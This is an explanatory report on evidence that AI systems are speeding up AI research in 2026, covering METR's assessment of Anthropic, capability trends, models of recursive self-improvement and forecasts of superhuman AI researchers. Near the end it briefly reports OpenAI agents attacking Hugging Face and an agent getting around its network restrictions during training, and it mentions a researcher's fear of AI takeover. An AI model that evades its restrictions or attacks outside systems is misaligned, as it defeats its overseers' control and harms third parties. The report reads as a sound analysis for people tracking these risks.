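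Small samples are a particular problem when the conclusion depends on nobody saying yes. If 20 randomly chosen laboratory employees all answer no, as many as 14% of the whole staff could still answer yes, at the usual 95% confidence level. Those few might be the people who use the most capable agents for the hardest work.

METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation. AI could speed up research substantially long before it replaced the researchers, and that could be dangerous too. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, because of its own tests and because nobody had reported the model automating a key field since its release. It recommended a larger survey with finer answer options and other kinds of evidence that would give earlier warning. It expected Anthropic to revise the report.

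By autumn 2026, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5, they had reported half that figure. Yet METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found Anthropic's models improving only about twice as fast as before. Overestimates could explain part of the gap, but some would remain even if every employee were right, because people who each finish 12 times as many tasks still share the same processors.

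## Whether progress has sped up: the evidence to late 2026

Public benchmark results show a clear change of pace in 2024 and only doubtful signs of another since then. The evidence for a second change comes mainly from Anthropic's unreleased models, which the company let METR examine in autumn 2026.

### The public record

The leading score on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose from 125.8 in March 2023 (GPT-4) to 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the leading score rose about 90% faster after April 2024, at about 15 points a year, up from roughly 8. The rate has hardly changed since then. Epoch AI put it at 14 points a year using data up to 1 September 2026, and the increase from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra equals about 16 points a year.

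METR's time horizons also began to grow faster around 2024:

| Model | Release | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first three figures are from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026. A correction in March cut the recent values by up to 20%. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update, put growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. METR's own fits give a doubling time of 131 days (about sevenfold a year) for models since 2023 and 89 days (about seventeenfold a year) for models since 2024. The speed-up is clear, but its size depends on where the fit starts. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable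 with its current tasks, so the time horizon can't show whether growth sped up again after Mythos Preview.

AI research agents probably didn't cause the 2024 change, since Claude wrote very little of Anthropic's code at the time. *METR Time Horizons* points instead to spending on reinforcement learning, and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027 because that spending can't keep rising as quickly. A developer that spends 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning can multiply that amount by ten at little extra cost, but once the share reaches half, it can't grow much faster than the whole budget.

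Progress on Epoch AI's index became about 1.9 times as fast while AI could do little research. If the pace rises by a similar factor again, the increase alone won't show that AI caused it.

### One model above the trend

In spring 2026, Anthropic fitted a straight line to the scores of eight of its leading models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, on its own version of the index, the AECI. The line rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model than Mythos Preview, was only 1.0 point above the line, within the margin of error.

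In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd offered several explanations that didn't require AI to be speeding up research. Mythos Preview could be a fluke, since a single model barely changes the best estimate of a trend. Anthropic had also been behind on Epoch AI's index and might simply have caught up. Or it might have increased training compute by an unusually large amount. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it was about five times as large. Such a jump brings forward later gains, and a company can't keep repeating it at that rate. Outsiders needed Anthropic's internal data to test these explanations.

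### What METR examined

METR carried out its assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published it on 5 November. Its staff did about 15 interviews and met frequently with two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring acceleration. The interviews did not cover particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information METR had asked for. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

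Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of the data. Most of it bears on one of five questions:

| Data | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks | Are the models improving faster? |
| Training compute in each area | Does extra computing power explain the change? |
| Headcount, and which staff produced which advances | Do extra researchers explain it? |
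| Algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning | Is research producing more? |
| Surveys, amount of code and spending on agents | How much do staff rely on AI? |

METR estimated that since October 2025 the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, Chan and Huamani quote METR as saying that Anthropic gained as much over the past year as it had from October 2023 to October 2025.

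The figure is the ratio of two slopes, as Thomas explains in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*. If the index had been rising by 15 points a year and then rose by 30 points a year, the ratio would be two. The figure does not measure how much time each team saves or how soon the next Claude will arrive.

METR's overall judgement was less precise. Most project staff thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. A confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within a chosen statistical method. Thomas notes that the estimate varies by more than this interval when the method changes. The interval also leaves out any doubt about whether the index measures the right abilities.

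METR had not expected such a large change. It had reasoned that research gets harder as it advances and depends on growing compute, so a marked acceleration would require an unusual increase in something else. Its finding is therefore less likely to reflect confirmation bias, though its data are no more precise.

### Unreleased models

Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had already reported an acceleration of 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training the first in July, the second in August or September and the third in September or October.

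These internal models largely rule out the possibility that Mythos Preview was a fluke. Mowshowitz argues that someone who looked only at released models could see a single step up at Mythos Preview in an otherwise unchanged trend, but that the internal models show this reading is wrong. The internal models may also help explain why Epoch AI's index showed no new change in slope by September, since the index relies on models that outsiders can test.

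If a chart dated older, released models by their release and newer, unreleased ones by the end of their training, the newer ones would appear some months too early and the recent slope would look too steep. The 1.7 estimate is less prone to this error because it leaves out the newest models. The two estimates are close anyway, since 1.7 is well inside METR's interval.

### Training compute and AI's share

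Training compute alone can explain a steeper line only if it grew at a faster rate than before, because Anthropic was also adding compute during the earlier period. Suppose each tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points to a model's score. If a developer increases its compute tenfold every year, the score rises by 10 points a year. To raise it by 19 points a year through compute alone, the developer would have to increase compute about 79-fold every year.

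METR had Anthropic's compute figures and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. This also weakens the idea that the acceleration appeared just because Mythos Preview was an unusually large model, at least for the trend as a whole.

METR attributed most of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI and estimated its share at about 80%, though with great uncertainty. It based this partly on ruling out training compute as the explanation. Anthropic's staff also used AI heavily, and their interviews and survey answers were consistent with a doubling of the pace. METR gave little weight to the staff's twelvefold estimates, which came from informal Slack polls. Staff told METR that AI sped up research mostly by assisting people, and that fully autonomous contributions were still secondary.

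METR also thought that AI's share had grown over time and that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. The 80% figure therefore applies to October 2026, and the average for the whole year was presumably lower.

The speed-up that an 80% share implies depends on how AI combines with the other causes. A pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above the old pace of 1. If the contributions add up, AI supplied 0.72 of the increase and everything else supplied 0.18. Without AI the pace would have been 1.18, so AI made progress 1.9 / 1.18 = 1.61 times as fast. If the contributions multiply, AI's factor is 1.9^0.8 = 1.67 and the factor for everything else is 1.9^0.2 = 1.14. The same calculation for METR's wider range gives:

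| Total acceleration | Speed-up from AI if causes add | Speed-up from AI if causes multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| 1.9 | 1.61 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 2.14 | 2.41 |

The choice of method makes little difference near the central estimate, and matters far less than the uncertainty about the total acceleration. If AI accounts for 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, then under either method AI alone made progress about 1.6 or 1.7 times as fast, which is less than a doubling.

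### Computing power for experiments

METR's finding about training compute leaves out the compute that researchers use to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share falls below half once this R&D compute is counted separately. His argument uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

pace of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

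Labour here includes work by both people and AI. Because both exponents are below 1, doubling either input less than doubles the pace, but doubling both doubles it:

| Increase in research labour | Pace if R&D compute stays the same | Pace if R&D compute rises by the same factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 3.2 times | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| 12 times | 3.9 | 12 |

If compute had stayed the same, AI would have had to multiply research labour by about 3.2 to account for the whole acceleration. If compute had risen in step with labour, a factor of 1.9 would have been enough, and compute would account for 45% of the acceleration. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic had a strong incentive to increase both together, since researchers with more ideas need more processors to test them.

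By a rough calculation, AI's share could fall below half. If METR's 80% covers both inputs and both grew by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of that 80%, or 44% of the whole acceleration. AI would then have made progress about 1.3 times as fast.

However, AI may be the reason for the extra compute. If Anthropic added processors because its agents could use them, a company without those agents would also have had less compute. Tadepalli estimates how much slower research would be if the agents disappeared but the processors stayed. A higher share makes sense if the question is how fast Anthropic would have progressed had it never had the agents. Tadepalli is more interested in what regulators could control, and concludes that his result favours limits on R&D compute. His correction also depends on how much that compute actually grew, because a company with an incentive to buy processors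 may not be able to get them.

The amount of code merged is another rough check on AI's contribution. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied standard economic models to the eightfold rise in code that Anthropic's staff merged. He found that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output. This assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling labour without adding compute speeds up progress by a factor of 1.46. Kwa's result is therefore compatible with a large contribution from AI, but doesn't establish that AI caused most of a 1.9-fold acceleration.

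### Verifiable tasks, a low baseline and rival companies

The AECI covers tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Models are likely to improve fastest on such tasks, because reinforcement learning and research agents both work best with a clear score. METR warned that the acceleration might not extend to messier tasks. It also said its estimate could be too low, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and the AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects in the real world. These caveats don't fully cancel out, so the finding is much firmer for well-specified tasks than for capability in general.

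METR also warned that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger than it was. If the normal rate was 20% higher than the measured one, the estimated acceleration falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. It would disappear only if the normal rate was 90% higher. An unusually slow baseline could therefore explain part of the estimated acceleration, but probably not all of it.

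One reason for a slow start could be that Anthropic was behind its rivals, as Todd suggested in spring. A company that is behind can improve quickly by adopting methods that already worked elsewhere, but this advantage shrinks as it catches up. But Todd also thought Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend in agentic coding, and Anthropic's later models continued the faster rise, so catching up is a poor explanation for the whole year. It could still have contributed, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on Epoch AI's index in September.

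The assessment covers only one company, and Epoch AI's steady slope is evidence against an industry-wide doubling, at least among released models. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors on 16 November. Their first assessments cover alignment and safeguards, so they may not measure the pace of research. OpenAI later released data on its models' perplexity over time, but perplexity measures prediction error and the AECI uses task scores, so the two trends aren't directly comparable.

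### The hidden evidence

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state whether they depended on redacted material.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that an exact account of the causes would be commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement lends them some support, but he is not independent, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to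 the public that month.

Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. METR is more cautious, saying that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. METR conceded that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. Its finding that no major bottleneck was likely to stop progress in the next 12 months is especially hard to assess, because the underlying analysis is redacted and METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as more data arrived.

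### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic treats a dramatic acceleration of its research as an early warning of danger, and the dispute is over whether the speedup has reached a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

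METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

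In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to Mowshowitz. The later Haiku card gave 1.7, and METR then gave 1.9. These figures, published over a few weeks, are not evidence that the speed-up was growing, because the September figure was only a lower bound and much of the later increase came from adding models to the calculation. Anthropic's private estimate had also been close to two in August.

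Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from the November report and Anthropic's policy that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold. The total acceleration of 1.9 is too close to two for the data to settle whether it has. But the August statement was about how much AI speeds up research, and if AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, that effect is only 1.6 or 1.7. Tadepalli's argument would put it lower still. On 5 November, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood in relation to its policy.

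## When the feedback would sustain itself, and what forecasters expect

METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, but this finding covers one company over one year. Whether the pace keeps rising depends on how much each improvement in AI helps researchers find the next one. Economists have worked out how large this effect would have to be, but the data for checking whether it is that large are poor.

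### One-off gains and faster research

Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples every year, so that each year a developer needs a third as much training compute to reach the same capability. A new architecture that doubles efficiency then equals ln 2 / ln 3 = 0.63 of a year's progress, or about 7.6 months. If efficiency goes on tripling each year afterwards, the architecture provides a level gain, meaning that the developer stays about 7.6 months ahead of where it would have been but the lead doesn't grow.

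If AI doubles the speed of research, efficiency rises ninefold in a year instead of threefold. The developer is one year ahead of its old path after one year and three years ahead after three. Because the lead keeps growing, it soon outweighs the gain from any single invention.

New architectures have so far produced one-time gains rather than a faster rate of progress. Primer, a 2021 transformer variant that needed about a third of the usual compute, gave a gain equal to about a year of progress on this measure. Looped transformers have mostly saved parameters rather than compute, so their gain may be much smaller. But once AI does research, a one-time gain can also speed up later progress, because a developer that halves the compute its agents need can run twice as many on the same processors.

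### Returns to research

A simple model of this feedback has one equation for efficiency:

A = K^r

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, K is all the research done so far, and r is the returns to research, meaning the number of times efficiency doubles each time K doubles. Doubling K multiplies efficiency by 2.3 if r is 1.2 and by 1.6 if r is 0.7.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of processors. When efficiency (A) doubles, the same processors can run twice as many AI researchers of the same ability, so research speed is proportional to A.

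To double A, K has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before, but the research goes twice as fast. The time for each doubling, compared with the one before, is

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If the first doubling takes two months, the model gives:

| r | Each doubling takes, compared with the last | Time for 5 doublings | Time for 10 doublings |
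|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 8 months | 13 months |
| 1 | the same time | 10 months | 20 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 20 months | 9 years |

Progress speeds up without limit if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. With r = 1.2, the equation predicts infinitely many doublings of efficiency within about 18 months, though a real process would run into some limit first. With r = 0.7, AI that had fully replaced human researchers would still improve itself more and more slowly. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion leaves out the condition that r must be above 1.

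### How well anyone knows r

While people do the research, r can be estimated from history by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, if both have grown steadily. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, which gives r = 1, the dividing line.

Their figure for efficiency is one of several they list. If research effort triples every year, the others imply very different values of r:

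| Estimated yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r | Value of a one-off doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (pretraining, small models) | 0.4 | 21 months |
| 2.5 times (pretraining, frontier models) | 0.8 | 9 months |
| 3 times (pretraining) | 1.0 | 7.6 months |
| 3.5 times (all of training) | 1.1 | 6.6 months |
| 10 times (all of training) | 2.1 | 3.6 months |

Other researchers' estimates also fall on both sides of 1. In 2024 Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, whose developers keep unusually complete records. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a central value of 1.2 for AI software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which is wide enough to include both rapidly accelerating progress and feedback that quickly dies out.

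Research effort is no easier to measure. Outsiders know how many people the laboratories employ but not how many do research, and they know almost nothing about spending on research agents. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year and efficiency has not kept up, r is lower now than it was historically.

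Growth in training compute makes the record harder still to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many algorithmic advances pay off mainly in large training runs. They illustrate an extreme case with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A from 10 to 20 does nothing until T grows as well. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, so the historical record can't show how far better algorithms would have taken developers without it. However, researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they expected to have more compute. If it stopped growing, they might look for a different kind.

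The value of r can also change over time. A kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast, however many agents work on it. If AI mainly improves parts of training with limited room for improvement, progress could accelerate for a while and then slow down, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

### Work that people still have to do

The model above assumes that AI does all the research. Sarma and colleagues found in October that no AI system the laboratories have disclosed sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor. As long as people do part of the work, Amdahl's law limits the gain. If AI makes 80% of the work 12 times as fast, the factor Anthropic's staff reported for their own productivity, the whole goes 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/12) = 3.75 times as fast:

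| Share of the work AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI is 12 times as fast | Overall speed-up if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.75 | 5 |
| 95% | 7.7 | 20 |
| 99% | 10.8 | 100 |

The remaining human work also weakens the feedback. In the first row, people's tasks now take up three-quarters of the time, so making AI 1% faster speeds up research by only 0.25%. For the loop to sustain itself, r would have to be above 4 instead of above 1. With r = 1.2, the loop would sustain itself only if AI's tasks took up more than 83% of the remaining time. If AI is 12 times as fast as people, its tasks reach that share only when it has taken over more than 98% of the original work.

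A laboratory could therefore automate most of its research and see a large but limited speed-up, then a much larger one when AI takes over the last few per cent. This makes it risky to extrapolate from today's figures in either direction. The last tasks may be the hardest to automate, since they probably include choosing research directions.

### Research with the same number of processors

AI researchers also need processors for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. If a laboratory gets ten times as much research labour but no more processors, the gain depends on how well labour can replace experiments. Better researchers might choose more informative experiments, run smaller ones or find bugs that would otherwise waste a run.

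Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is 0, more of one input can't make up for a shortage of the other. If it is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity from spending at four leading laboratories over the previous decade. One version of their model gave about 2.6, but another, in which useful experiments have to grow along with frontier models, gave a value close to 0. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

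The difference matters a great deal. If labour and compute start out equally important, ten times the labour with the same compute gives:

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 2.6 | 4.6 times as fast |
| 1 | 3.2 times as fast |
| 0 | no faster |

Greenblatt's formula, which Tadepalli used to divide up Anthropic's acceleration, assumes an elasticity of 1 and gives labour an exponent of 0.55. If AI multiplies only the labour, r must exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8, for the loop to sustain itself. That threshold may be too high, because better algorithms also let each experiment use less compute, so a laboratory can run more of them on the same processors. But this helps only if small experiments remain informative about large models.

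A randomised trial could settle much of this. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams different amounts of labour and compute, then comparing their progress. A cheaper alternative is to ask managers how much more they could achieve with twice the researchers, twice the processors or both.

Infobae reports that METR had little confidence in its finding that no such bottleneck was likely to stop Anthropic in the next 12 months.

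### Davidson's case for an explosion

Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, has made one of the most detailed cases that automated research could accelerate on its own. He and Houlden estimated that once AI could do all the work of AI research, there would be a 60% chance that software improvements alone would fit more than three years of progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance that they would fit more than ten years into the same period. These probabilities depend heavily on the assumed range for r, so they share its weaknesses.

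In April 2026 Davidson, Houlden and two economists, Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek, extended the argument to several kinds of research at once. Better software can help engineers design better chips, and better chips can speed up software research. Suppose a 1% improvement in either field speeds up its own progress by 0.7% and the other's by 0.4%. Neither field could sustain an acceleration by itself, because 0.7 is below 1. But if both improve by 1%, each progresses 1.1% faster, so together they can. With more than two fields, the acceleration can sustain itself if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these effects is greater than 1.

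In another loop, more capable models earn more revenue, which pays for more processors and data, and these lead to more capable models. Cunningham and colleagues expect these wider loops to be slower than software feedback. They also depend on politics. For example, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

METR's finding doesn't test Davidson's main premise, because people still direct the research at Anthropic and we can't infer from the pace of that research what r would be without them. The finding does make full automation, his starting point, look closer than most forecasters had thought. It also weakens the objection that AI assistance produces code without speeding up progress.

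### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues instead estimate the strength of the loop as it works now, with people still in it. They follow a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency through three steps:

1. The gain adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index.
2. The more capable model adds some amount to research effort.
3. Each extra 1% of research effort eventually adds about 1% to efficiency, since they take r to be 1.

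The loop sustains itself only if the gain at the end is larger than the 1% at the start. Each point on the index would therefore have to add more than about 15% to research effort, since 15% × 0.065 is roughly 1%.

To see how close AI was to this threshold, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with models from spring 2026. Anthropic's models gained about 16 points in that time. Claude hardly sped up the work of Anthropic's staff at the start, but by spring 2026 the staff estimated that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is 9% a point, well below the 15% threshold. The true figure was probably lower, because people overestimate how much AI helps them and because their labour is only one input to research. A twofold rise would be just over 4% a point.

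However, 9% is an average over more than a year. If the effect rose steadily from 3% for the first point to 15% for the last, the average would still be 9%, but the loop would have reached the threshold by the end. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

A loop can also speed up progress a lot without sustaining itself. At 9% a point, each 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of about 0.6%, which leads to another 0.36%, and so on. The total is 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times the original gain. If the loop stays at that strength, progress speeds up to 2.5 times its pace without AI and stays at that pace as long as people and processors keep increasing at the old rate.

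The same formula can be applied to METR's finding. If AI alone had made Anthropic's progress 1.6 or 1.7 times as fast, a loop strength of about 0.4 would explain it, which is less than half the strength needed for self-sustaining acceleration. But the formula applies only after the loop has had time to take full effect. A loop that had recently become much stronger could also produce a 1.7-fold speed-up that was still growing. METR's result is therefore good evidence that the loop has some strength, but it doesn't establish whether the loop has crossed the threshold.

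Even if AI progress accelerates, it may not do so in everything AI can do. Models that improve quickly at optimising code could find algorithms that make them even better at this, without getting much better at medicine or management. Cunningham and colleagues consider such a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. They add that a narrow system could still discover something of general use, such as a way for models to keep learning from a few examples after release.

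### Naam's objection

The technology writer and novelist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In a guest post on the blog Noahpinion, he argues that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, and even stronger to run away. He expects superhuman AI in fields where a computer can check every answer, such as formal mathematics, but doubts it will extend to research in general without a conceptual breakthrough.

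Naam's best evidence is from OpenAI. On research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. Their 80% horizon, the task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time, was about 15 minutes, and it was no higher in July than in the first seven months of 2026 as a whole. Given GPT-5.6 Sol's score on Epoch AI's index, Naam would expect it to have an 80% horizon of about four hours on METR's software tasks, which is 16 times as long. Fully automated research would require AI to complete long chains of research tasks, so a model that needs help with one in five of them would soon get stuck.

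The comparison is rough, as Naam acknowledges, because the two sets of tasks differ. It also measures how independently an agent works rather than how useful it is. An agent that needs one correction an hour can still save a researcher most of a day, and METR found that Anthropic's acceleration came mainly from AI assisting people.

If Naam defines loop strength as Cunningham and colleagues do, METR's result conflicts with his estimate. A loop that needed to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself would have a strength of 0.1 to 0.2 and make progress only 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast. METR's central estimate suggests that the loop needs to be about two and a half times stronger. Naam's estimate would still fit the bottom of METR's range, where AI makes progress about 1.2 times as fast. It would also nearly fit Tadepalli's argument about R&D compute, which reduces AI's contribution to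 about 1.3. METR's report makes a factor of ten hard to defend, but a factor of four or five remains possible.

### The AI Futures forecast

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, moved its dates forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. They define SAR roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

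They took METR's figures to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the fastest version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They then estimated the arrival of an SAR in several ways:

| Method | Date for an SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
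| Extend staff's own estimates of their uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research Claude does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each index point on research | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Davidson, assuming that software feedback does sustain itself | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

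The methods mostly agree, but they are not independent. Several rely on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic reports about itself, so one error could move many of the dates. The last row is especially sensitive. When an event happens in less than 4% of a model's runs, those runs tend to have extreme settings, which also produce an early SAR. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to show only a 1.2-fold effect in May, the predicted date moved later. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they had not worked out why their earlier model was wrong.

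The group's dates have also moved both later and earlier. Its *AI 2027* scenario, from April 2025, described AI automating coding and reaching superintelligence in 2027. In December 2025 its new model put superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, and Kokotajlo said that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder, an easier milestone than an SAR, is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In August the AI Futures Project reported that its dates had moved slightly earlier again. Revising forecasts in public is good practice, but swings of several years within twelve months show how much these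 dates depend on the latest evidence.

Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the new dates move in the right direction but go too far. He puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress soon, with a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months, and has called for a pause.

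### Other forecasts and targets

In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. *2027*, a November commentary, reports that on 12 October he moved his most likely year for full recursive self-improvement from 2028 to 2027. His main doubt had been whether AI could learn to judge which experiments are worth running, but new results, including those from TasteVal, reduced that doubt. But TasteVal's two measures improved at such different rates that they support very different dates.

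OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and The Indian Express reports that the company says it is making strong progress. A target is not a probability estimate, and OpenAI would gain customers and investors if people believed it. The company met its September target for a research intern, but that target was much easier to meet.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panels give far later dates for a harder milestone. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the institute asked when most of its panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Its definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. Assuming it happens by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters,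 people with strong records in forecasting contests.

These dates don't directly contradict an SAR in 2027, which would only have to be good at AI research. Someone could consistently expect both if they thought skill at AI research would spread slowly to other work. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can do all white-collar work to follow an SAR closely, so most of the disagreement is probably about how quickly that skill would spread. The panel also answered before METR's report and may answer differently next time.

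Forecasts of acceleration itself have lately been too low. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate is already well above that range, though Tadepalli's calculation would put the speedup at the upper end.

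### Pauses as a brake

Any forecast that assumes no slowdown could fail if companies or governments choose to slow down. AI companies paused some of their work several times in 2026, mostly in response to security incidents rather than the pace of research. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks that summer.

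KSL reports that on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Eight days later an OpenAI agent got around its network restrictions during training. OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, according to the Associated Press, and shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months after the incident.

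A short pause, like a level gain in reverse, delays progress without changing its pace. If a company stops for two weeks and then carries on as before, every later model arrives about two weeks late. The delay may be shorter if researchers use the time to prepare experiments or move their processors to other projects. To change the pace, a limit would have to stay in place and restrict something research needs, such as computing power for experiments.

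If only one company accepts such a limit, it also risks losing its lead to competitors. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported Amodei's call, but President Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it.
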